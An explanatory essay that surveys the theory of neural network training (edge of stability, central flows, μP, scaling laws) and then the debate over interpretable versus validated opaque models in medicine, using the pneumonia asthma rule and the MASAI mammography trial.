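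A real network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and its sharpness is the largest of these curvatures. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give the example of a bowl with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, the limit on sharpness is about 22, and gradient descent reaches the bottom. At 0.11, the limit is about 18, so the steps diverge in the steep direction while converging in the gentle one.

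The textbook advice is to keep the learning rate below 2 / sharpness, and ideally at 1 / sharpness. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, quote the inequality behind it:

fall in loss ≥ ½ × learning rate × (2 − learning rate × sharpness) × (length of gradient)²

This holds if the sharpness never exceeds the value in the formula. For a sharpness of 10, the guaranteed fall is largest at a learning rate of 0.1 and disappears at 0.2.

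### Training at the limit

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of networks during training and found that successful runs routinely broke this rule. They computed every gradient from all the training examples, a method called full-batch gradient descent, so that random batches would not add noise to the results.

In one experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. The learning rate was 0.01, which puts the limit on sharpness at 200. The sharpness climbed steadily to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth in the steepest direction, a little farther each time, as the formula predicts. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump.

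The loss came back down and kept falling over the long run, with many short rises on the way, even though the classical analysis predicts that the swings would keep growing. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability and the earlier climb in sharpness progressive sharpening.

They also showed that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down. Once a run had settled at a sharpness of 200, they cut the learning rate by a third, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped near the new limit.

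The same thing happened in eleven small image networks, a transformer trained on text and a deep linear network. The sharpness ended up near 2 / learning rate with or without batch normalization, which complicates the idea that batch normalization works by smoothing the loss. Cohen and colleagues argue, however, that the two findings are compatible.

Following the textbook rule would make training a VGG network, a standard image classifier, much slower. When the network was trained with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, the learning rate would have to be less than 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, it took 329. Cohen and colleagues also tried resetting the learning rate to 1/sharpness at every step, which is supposedly ideal. This did much worse than a fixed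 rate of 1 divided by the starting sharpness, even though the fixed rate often made the loss go up.

So engineers who picked whatever rate worked best were right to ignore the theory. The formula is correct for a bowl-shaped loss, but a network's loss has a different shape, and the difference matters most at the learning rates people use.

These results are for full-batch training, which people almost never use. With small random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a value that can be calculated from the training settings, though larger learning rates and smaller batches still lead to lower sharpness. Progressive sharpening is also weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and nobody knows why it happens.

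### Why the loss doesn't blow up

Damian and colleagues found the explanation in a term that the classical analysis leaves out. Imagine the loss as a valley that gets narrower, with steeper walls, as it descends. Let x be the distance from the middle of the valley and z the position along it. Leaving out the downward slope of the valley floor, the loss is

½ × c(z) × x²

where the curvature c(z) increases with z. The slope in the x direction is c(z) × x, which changes sign from one wall to the other, and this makes the weights bounce between the walls. The slope in the z direction is ½ × c′(z) × x², where c′(z) is the rate at which the curvature grows along the valley. Because x is squared, this slope has the same sign on both walls. Every bounce therefore also moves the weights a little way back towards the wider part of the valley, and larger bounces move them farther. A bowl has the same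 curvature everywhere, so it has no such effect.

Damian and colleagues reduced the process to two equations. Here x is again the displacement in the steepest direction, and y is the sharpness minus its limit:

new x = −(1 + learning rate × y) × x

new y = y + learning rate × (α − ½βx²)

The number α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the oscillations lower it. Take a learning rate of 0.1, α = 2 and β = 1, and start with a sharpness of 25 and a displacement of 5. Over the next four steps:

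| Step | Displacement | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | −7.5 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 21.3 |
| 3 | −11.9 | 16.1 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 9.2 |

The first step multiplies the displacement by −1.5, as in the classical analysis. But by the third step, the growing swings have brought the sharpness below the limit of 20, and after that the swings shrink. When they are small enough, the sharpness climbs again and the cycle repeats. A change of variables turns the equations into a standard predator-prey model, in which the two populations also limit each other.

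In effect, gradient descent lowers the loss while staying in the region where the sharpness is at most 2 / learning rate. Damian and colleagues proved this under certain conditions, including that only one direction is at the limit. They assumed progressive sharpening without trying to explain it. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) analysed a simple function built to behave the same way and explained rigorously why the sharpness ends up so close to the limit. Mathematicians are still working on the subject, for instance in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

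### Averaging out the oscillations

In practice, several directions are usually at the limit together. Their oscillations affect one another, and the result is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore gave up on predicting individual swings and predicted only the average path of the weights. They call this path the central flow. With one direction at the limit, it follows this rule:

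change in weights = −learning rate × (slope of loss + ½σ² × slope of sharpness)

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. They didn't have to simulate the swings to find it, because the sharpness stays at the limit on average and only σ² = 2α/β makes the upward and downward effects cancel. With α = 2 and β = 1 as before, σ² is 4, so a typical swing is about 2.

The loss never rises along this path, so the jumps in the measured loss come from oscillations around the path. The learning rate sets both how fast the weights move along the path and the limit on sharpness, which changes where the path goes. Raising the learning rate therefore speeds up training but rules out more of the sharper solutions.

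To test the predictions, Cohen and colleagues ran real training and the central flow side by side from the same starting weights. They used six kinds of network, from an LSTM to a vision transformer, on a subset of CIFAR-10 or a number-sorting task. The flow's weights generally stayed close to the real ones throughout training, much closer than those of the usual approximation, which ignores oscillations. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve, most of the network's outputs and the size of the oscillations in each direction. This test is far stricter than those applied to most theories of deep learning, because one wrong term would make the two sets of weights drift apart over thousands of steps.

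The match gets worse at higher learning rates. At very high rates, real training sometimes diverges partway through, which never happens in the central flow. The match is also worse for networks that replace negative sums with zero, because this function has a sharp corner, and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. The method doesn't yet cover random batches or momentum (adding a fading sum of earlier gradients to each step), and it takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could only apply it to small networks. Most commercial training involves several of these conditions at once. Cohen and colleagues expect the results to hold for larger networks, because the edge of stability has been seen at larger scales too, but they couldn't test this.

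Cohen and colleagues also applied the method to RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and found an effect that is hard to see from its formula. At the edge of stability, doubling a high learning rate roughly doubles the swings, which quadruples the running average of squared gradients. RMSProp, like Adam, divides each step by the square root of that average, so the steps stay about the same size. A higher learning rate still speeds up training, but indirectly, by steering the weights towards regions of lower curvature, where RMSProp takes longer steps. When they removed this steering from the central flow, the loss fell more slowly.

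All this explains what the learning rate does but not which value to choose. Cohen and colleagues treat the loss as a black box, and their theory doesn't cover how lower sharpness affects what a network learns.

### From a narrow network to a wide one

Theory does give engineers a learning rate in one common situation, when they have found a good rate for a small network and want to train one with many more units per layer.

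Under standard scaling, the default in most software, the team can't reuse the old rate. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, at widths from 256 to 8,192 units. The best learning rate changed about tenfold over this range. The rate that worked best for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest one or made its training diverge.

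The reason is that random numbers tend to cancel when added, while coordinated ones don't. The sum of 256 numbers that are randomly +1 or −1 is typically about 16 away from zero, and for 4,096 such numbers it is about 64. Standard scaling therefore divides the random starting weights by the square root of the width, so that a unit's sum starts out at a similar size in any network. But gradient descent adjusts all of a unit's weights to move its sum in a useful direction, so these changes add up. If each change adds 1 to the sum, 256 changes add 256 and 4,096 changes add 4,096. A learning rate that changes the sum moderately at width 256 can therefore change it 16 times as much at width 4,096.

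With Adam, the correction is simple. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient, so the learning rate for hidden layers should be inversely proportional to the width. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a full set of such rules. These are the rules for a team that found 0.001 to be the best rate at width 256:

| Weights | Adam learning rate, width 256 | Adam learning rate, width 4,096 | Variance of starting weights, compared with width 256 |
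|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 0.001 | 0.001 | The same |
| Hidden weights | 0.001 | 0.0000625 | 1/16 |
| Output weights | 0.001 | 0.0000625 | 1/256 |

The input weights keep their learning rate because the number of inputs, such as pixels, doesn't grow with the width. Dividing the learning rate by 16 everywhere would slow down the first layer for no reason. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the widest transformers with standard scaling did worse than μP transformers of the same width, even after their learning rate was tuned separately, because a single rate can't suit every layer.

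The mathematics behind μP comes from studying networks as their width goes to infinity. Under some scaling rules, the hidden activations of a very wide network barely change during training, and the network learns only by combining them differently. It then behaves like a kernel machine, which Rahimi and Recht had approximated with random features. Under μP, the activations change noticeably during training however wide the network is. Yang and colleagues argue that μP is the only scaling that lets people reuse settings from one width at another.

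The procedure is to set up the large model with μP, tune a small version of it, and copy the settings. Yang and colleagues tested it on two well-known language models:

| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Cost of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 350 million parameters | 13 million parameters | About the same as one pretraining run of BERT-large |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 40 million parameters | 7% of the cost of pretraining the large model |

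Both of Yang and colleagues' carefully tuned models beat the published scores, but the original teams had tuned their models by other means. The results show that tuning helps even when it takes little compute, but they don't show how close the copied settings came to the best possible ones.

Weight decay and other measures against overfitting don't carry over, and μP has no rule for them, because they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. This matters because a wrong weight decay was enough to distort the comparisons between Muon and AdamW. Yang and colleagues found that other settings also transfer fairly well across depth, batch size and length of training, but they had no theory for this, only experiments. Simon and colleagues point out that even for width, the theory is about infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why transfer works so well at the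 widths people use.

A second rule links the learning rate to the batch size. For plain gradient descent on random batches, doubling both leaves the path of training nearly unchanged if training covers the same number of examples. Engineers used this as a rule of thumb, and theorists later derived it by treating the random choice of examples as noise. For Adam, they calculated that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. Going from batches of 256 examples to 1,024 therefore calls for quadrupling the learning rate with plain gradient descent, but only doubling it with Adam.

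Both rules adapt an existing learning rate to a new situation, but people still find that original rate by trial and error.

### Scaling laws

Companies also use small models to predict how well a large one will do. Within a family of similar networks, the test loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the training data or the amount of computation grows. These curves are called scaling laws, and they have the form of a power law:

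loss = constant × (computation)^(−exponent)

With Qiu and colleagues' exponent of about 0.05 for language models, doubling the computation lowers the loss by 3.4%, and ten times as much computation lowers it by 11%. The plot of loss against computation is a straight line on logarithmic axes. A team can train a few small models, draw the line through their losses and extend it to predict the loss of a model that needs a thousand times as much computation.

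Nobody knows why the exponent is 0.05 and not, say, 0.1. If the law continued to hold, halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation with an exponent of 0.05, but only about a thousand times as much with 0.1. Simon and colleagues list several proposed explanations, such as the number of dimensions along which the data vary, or superposition, in which features overlap inside the network. The architecture and the optimizer may also affect the exponent. No theory can yet reliably predict it from the data and the network's design.

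Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers could use long before Newton explained them. The comparison is reasonable, but it also shows the risk of relying on a law without an explanation, since nobody can work out where it will stop holding. Scaling laws also predict only a model's average loss, which isn't enough to tell which questions the model will get right.

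### Will there be a scientific theory of deep learning?

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory. The fourteen researchers, who include Jeremy Cohen, call it learning mechanics. It would describe the training process in terms of averages and totals, much as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without tracking each molecule. They give five lines of evidence:

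- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as the deep linear networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed.
- Networks become simpler to describe as their width or depth goes to infinity.
- Simple laws describe some overall measurements, as with scaling laws and the edge of stability.
- Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training, as μP does for width and learning rate.
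- Different networks often end up with similar solutions.

The evidence for the last point is striking but incomplete. Two image generators with different architectures produced almost identical pictures from the same random noise. Language models and image models also represent things in more similar ways as they improve. If the result hardly depends on the design, a simple explanation may exist. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that how similar two networks look depends heavily on the measure used.

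The fourth point is the strongest, because engineers can act on it. The first is weaker than it looks, because each solvable model captures one aspect of real training and no model combines them. For example, linear networks can't learn complicated patterns, and the simplest infinitely wide networks don't learn new features.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory still plays little role in daily practice, and write that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science". They cite Rahimi in the same passage, accepting his description more than eight years after his talk. They also use two of LeCun's examples, the steam engine and the airplane, to argue that theory often follows invention. They see the two points as compatible, because a field full of working methods that nobody can explain is a good place to look for a theory.

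Simon and colleagues also answer the main arguments for giving up on a theory. One is that researchers have tried for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that other sciences took just as long. Another is that theorists understand only models far simpler than a modern language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory will take a long time, but argue that partial theories are already useful, and μP is evidence for this. A third is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that people and AI will do it together, and add that people will need a theory they can understand if they want to oversee AI.

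Some sceptics say the field needs a theory of data instead. A network can learn from photographs or English text only because these have structure, and two networks with quite different designs often do equally well on them. Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs both theories. That seems right, since how a network handles new examples depends on both how it learns and the data it learned from. But their evidence that different networks reach similar solutions suggests that much of the missing explanation lies in the data, and they call the theory of data an open problem.

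Critics of the paper have accepted most of its individual results but questioned how useful they are. The clearest practical success is μP, and much of it can be derived from a small linear network or found by experiment. For example, the argument above about which sums cancel doesn't require infinitely wide networks. This is a fair criticism of the more advanced mathematics, but not of theory in general. A short argument showing that an engineer should divide the learning rate by 16 is the kind of simple theorem Rahimi asked for.

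It is harder to establish how much companies rely on μP. Imbue, where Simon works, said in a post announcing Simon and colleagues' paper that developers now use μP to train production-scale language models. The post doesn't name any of these models or give the savings. Critics doubt that the theory has made much difference to the people who train the largest models.

Critics also object that the theory mostly explains things people already knew. The edge of stability partly supports this objection, because Cohen and colleagues discovered it by measurement and the explanation came afterwards. The central flow went further and predicted the size of the swings and the path of the weights in several kinds of network, but it hasn't yet led to a better optimizer. Simon and colleagues' own list of open problems includes why the sharpness rises, why some optimizers work better than others, and whether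 anyone can eliminate hyperparameters altogether.

The title may also be too ambitious, because even a complete learning mechanics would describe training as a whole, not what a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this limit, comparing learning mechanics to physics, the tracing of features and circuits inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. They still hope that learning mechanics will make AI safer, because regulators need clear terms for what they regulate and because it could give the work on trained networks a firmer basis. But a doctor couldn't use a theory of learning rates to find out why a network rated one patient as low-risk.

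## A pneumonia risk model and the dispute over high-stakes use

In the mid-1990s, a team of American researchers decided against trying out their most accurate model for pneumonia risk, a neural network that rated some patients as low-risk without anyone being able to say why. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, described the decision in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), written with Lou and colleagues. People who argue about opaque models in medicine still cite the decision.

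### The asthma rule

The project aimed to predict the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die, as about one in ten did. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Treating low-risk patients at home saves money and is safer for them, because they could catch other infections in hospital.

Caruana and colleagues report accuracy as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network scored 0.86. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the patient's measurements into a probability, scored 0.77. On a second dataset, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

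The team had also tried a method that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate than the network, but people could read its rules. One was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals had used this pattern to decide whom to admit, they would have sent home patients with asthma, whose lower death rate depended on that care.

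The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern from the same data. The researchers knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without asthma patients or removing asthma from its inputs. They were more worried about mistakes they hadn't found. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If hospitals also treated pregnant women more aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

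### A model made of curves

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 features such as age, temperature and blood test results. They used a generalized additive model:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + ...

Each f is a curve that the program learns from the data. Logistic regression has the same form, but each f has to be a straight line. The risk score is the logarithm of the odds of dying, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns it into a probability. A score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%, and adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

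Some features matter in combination, so the program also looks for pairs that improve the predictions. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which brought the model to 56 terms, including those for single features. A person can look at each term separately, as a graph for a single feature or a heat map for a pair.

The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to about 50, crosses zero around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. The asthma term, like the old rule, lowers the risk. Suppose it is −0.3, and take an 86-year-old with asthma and a temperature of 41.6 °C for whom all the other terms are zero. An expert can leave the asthma term alone, delete it or redraw it:

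| Asthma term | Calculation | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as learned | −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 − 0.3 = −1.15 | 24% |
| 0, deleted | −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85 | 30% |
| +0.3, redrawn | −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 + 0.3 = −0.55 | 37% |

The edit affects only patients with asthma and leaves the other curves unchanged. But the expert can't work out from the records how high to set the new value, because few of these patients went without intensive care. The expert therefore replaces a number known to be wrong with a guess based on medical knowledge. It also matters that nobody retrains the model afterwards. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining changes the remaining curves, because features are correlated. A retrained model could, for example, recover part of the asthma pattern from wheezing, which is also in the data.

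They found two more suspicious terms by reading the graphs. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps again because such patients got earlier or more aggressive care, though nobody has confirmed this. The original project had not noticed either term, which is good evidence that its team was right to worry about undiscovered mistakes. The heart-rate graph also had an odd shape, because the dataset had no heart rates between 40 and 120. Someone had entered every normal rate as zero, which affected 91% of the patients.

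Caruana and colleagues compared the additive model's AUC with those of other methods, and repeated the comparison on a larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Easy to read? | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
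| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

So the readable model did as well as the unreadable ones in the comparison, which didn't include neural networks. If the 1990s network kept its lead of 0.02 over logistic regression, it would score about 0.86, level with the additive model. The abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, also describes the two as equally accurate. But the network had been only slightly ahead on this dataset. The paper gives no result for the additive model on the other dataset, where the network had led by 0.09, so it doesn't show that a readable model could have closed the larger gap.

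Calling the readmission model "easy to read" is also an overstatement, because it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk and reading the top few. A doctor can learn a lot about one patient that way, but nobody is likely to check all 4,000 terms for another asthma rule. Lipton's warning that a large enough linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network applies here too.

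### Which tests would have caught the rule?

A test on held-back patients would not have caught the asthma rule. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die when they get intensive care, and that 15% would die at home. The hospital's records contain only the 5% rate, so a model that predicts 5% would score better on the test than one that predicts 15%. But a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know the 15% figure, and relying on the 5% prediction would be dangerous.

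Data from a second hospital wouldn't help if that hospital also sends asthma patients to intensive care. Running the network silently for a year while doctors carried on as before wouldn't help either, because the patients would still get the treatment that makes the prediction come true. Caruana (2017) argued more generally, in a conference talk, that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data, wouldn't be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

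A randomised trial could have caught the rule, because it would have changed who went to hospital and counted the deaths, but the harm would have been easy to miss in the totals. Suppose a trial has two groups of 2,000 patients, each including 100 people with asthma, and doctors follow the network's advice in one group. In that group 15 of the asthma patients die, compared with 5 in the other. Of the remaining 1,900 patients, about 209 die in each group, give or take 14 by chance, and that variation could hide the ten extra deaths. Researchers who counted the asthma patients separately would probably notice the difference, but they would need a reason to do so, and by then some patients would have died because of the mistake. In practice, doctors would probably have ignored advice to send asthma patients home, but they might have followed it for a group whose risk they knew less about.

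### Readable models or proven ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would choose the additive model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose workings show the reason for an answer, rather than add post-hoc explanations to opaque ones. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, she says, complicated and simple methods often perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and her team gained much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again.

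Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations partly on logical grounds. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. An explanation can also predict a model's answers well while giving the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin thinks they may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it.

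The pneumonia case supports her on this point. If someone in 1995 had explained the neural network with a simpler model that agreed with it on 99% of patients, and fewer than 1% of the patients were pregnant, the explanation could have been wrong about every pregnant patient and still looked excellent. It would then have hidden the kind of mistake the team feared.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is harder to generalise. She writes that COMPAS is no more accurate than a model with three rules about age and past crimes, but COMPAS is opaque partly because a company keeps it secret, and both models use data from a questionnaire or a criminal record. A mammogram has millions of pixels, and none means anything alone. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though she thinks some of it can be built in without losing accuracy. She also accepts that some high-stakes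 task might require a black box, but says she has not encountered one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same view and adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

Correcting a readable model also depends on the judgment of the people who read it. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what every doctor knew. Experts would probably miss a false pattern that agreed with medical opinion, and they might delete a true one because it looked strange.

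Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't fully explain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They have also relied on plausible theories to choose treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that when knowledge of causes is this uncertain, verifying that a system gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it does so.

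This argument doesn't justify using the pneumonia network. A high AUC on old records shows that the network can predict deaths under the usual care, but hospitals wanted to use it to change that care. London's standard would require validating it for that purpose, which nobody had done. Hospitals don't always validate the models they use, either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI support for diagnosis, cites a sepsis prediction model that was already in use when an outside check found an AUC of only 0.63.

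In February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expressed a similar view on Twitter. He described a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%, and asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

It is hard to say yes to Hinton's question, but he assumes the cure rate is known, and establishing it is the difficult part. The pneumonia team had a number that looked like such a rate but measured something else. An average can also hide a bad result for a minority. If a surgeon cures 50% of a group that makes up one in twenty patients and 92% of everyone else, the overall cure rate is still about 90%, but patients in that group would be better off with the human. Hinton also leaves out the option Rudin would ask about, a readable system that does as well. His question works best as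 an argument against banning opaque systems outright, and is little help in deciding what evidence a hospital should ask for before using one.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam wrote *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) about a compromise that many hospitals and regulators hoped for, an opaque model with an explanation attached. They agreed with Rudin that such explanations are unreliable for individual decisions. In one of their examples, a network classifies a chest X-ray as pneumonia and a heat map marks an area of the lung. A doctor can't tell from the map whether the network responded to signs of infection, the outline of the heart or some texture that no person would use. People tend to assume that the network used the same features they would have. The map then reassures them without showing what the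 network used, much as saliency maps that had failed the sanity checks could still look sensible.

Their remedy was closer to London's than to Rudin's. They wanted thorough validation, and saw explanations mainly as a tool for developers looking for faults in a model. In the pneumonia case, whether validation caught the asthma rule would have depended on the kind of validation, since the rule would pass a test on any records from hospitals that treat asthma patients well.

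### Do explanations help doctors?

Ghassemi and her co-authors were making a prediction about how doctors behave, and experimenters have since tested it. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases came with a prediction from an accurate model, and some with one from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance so that it diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some of the predictions had a heat map as an explanation. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time:

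| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations should have been most useful with the biased model, because the heat maps could show that it was relying on something irrelevant. But the clinicians still did much worse than with no AI, and the small improvement from adding explanations could easily be due to chance.

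A 2025 experiment gave a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 skin images of melanomas and harmless moles. The dermatologists worked with a standard AI and with one that explained its answers in dermatologists' own terms, naming the visual signs it had found and showing where they were. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 2.8 points higher with the explanations. Identifying what the system found as well as where answers part of the complaint about heat maps. But the gain is small, and an average over all the images doesn't show whether the explanations helped doctors notice when the AI was wrong.

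Training doctors doesn't seem to be enough to solve that problem. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. In another trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. Researchers therefore have to measure what doctors do with a system to find out whether it improves care.

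### A randomised trial of an opaque system

The MASAI trial in Sweden, which tested AI in breast cancer screening, is the strongest evidence so far that people can validate a system without understanding how it reaches its answers. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial compared this practice with one in which AI decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

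Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of the two procedures, after staff had taken the images. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. In the AI group:

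1. a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of the examinations got each score;
2. one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10;
3. for scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists were told to display only after reading the images themselves;
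4. the radiologists were told to recall every woman in the top 1% for more tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The system gives scores and marks but no reasons. These were the main results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
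| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. The number of women recalled who did not have cancer was nearly the same, at 772 and 765.

These figures alone don't rule out a version of the asthma problem. The AI might have sent some dangerous cancers to a single reader who missed them, and a count of detected cancers would leave those out. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in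 advance that the AI procedure would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. It passed, since the upper limit of 1.18 is just under 1.20.

The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes the words "Fewer missed cancer cases", and there were 11 fewer, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, rose clearly from 73.8% to 80.5%, but most of the rise comes from the 76 extra cancers that screening found. Some of them would have surfaced later and done harm, but others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, which is reassuring. Sánchez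 points out that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Even so, this is the kind of evidence the pneumonia team lacked. The researchers let the AI change real patients' care, then waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Nobody had to explain any individual score or know why the training method had worked. This partly answers Rahimi and Recht, who had named health care as a field where alchemy was not good enough.

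In the trial, however, radiologists worked with the AI and still looked at every image, so it provides little evidence about an AI that works alone. It also can't rule out harm to small groups. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity across ages and breast densities, but a group that makes up 1% of women would have had about one interval cancer in each half of the trial, too few to reveal a doubled risk. And since the trial compared the AI with ordinary screening, it doesn't show whether a more readable system would have done as well, which is what Rudin would want to know.

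London's comparison with aspirin has another weakness, because companies keep updating their software, whereas aspirin is the same substance it was a century ago. MASAI used version 1.7 of its system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial mammography model. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but the two hardly differed on interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, though only on old images. A hospital that installs a new version is relying on a trial of a different model, and somebody has to decide how large a change requires a new trial.

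Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University. Britain is running its own trial first. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces a study of nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites that will test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most images. The trial has more than six times as many women as MASAI, so it should be able to detect problems in smaller groups of women.

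### What the law asks for

European law gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions made using AI, though it doesn't make hospitals choose between a readable model and a proven one. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person affected by an organisation's decision can ask it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The current wording is in *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website.

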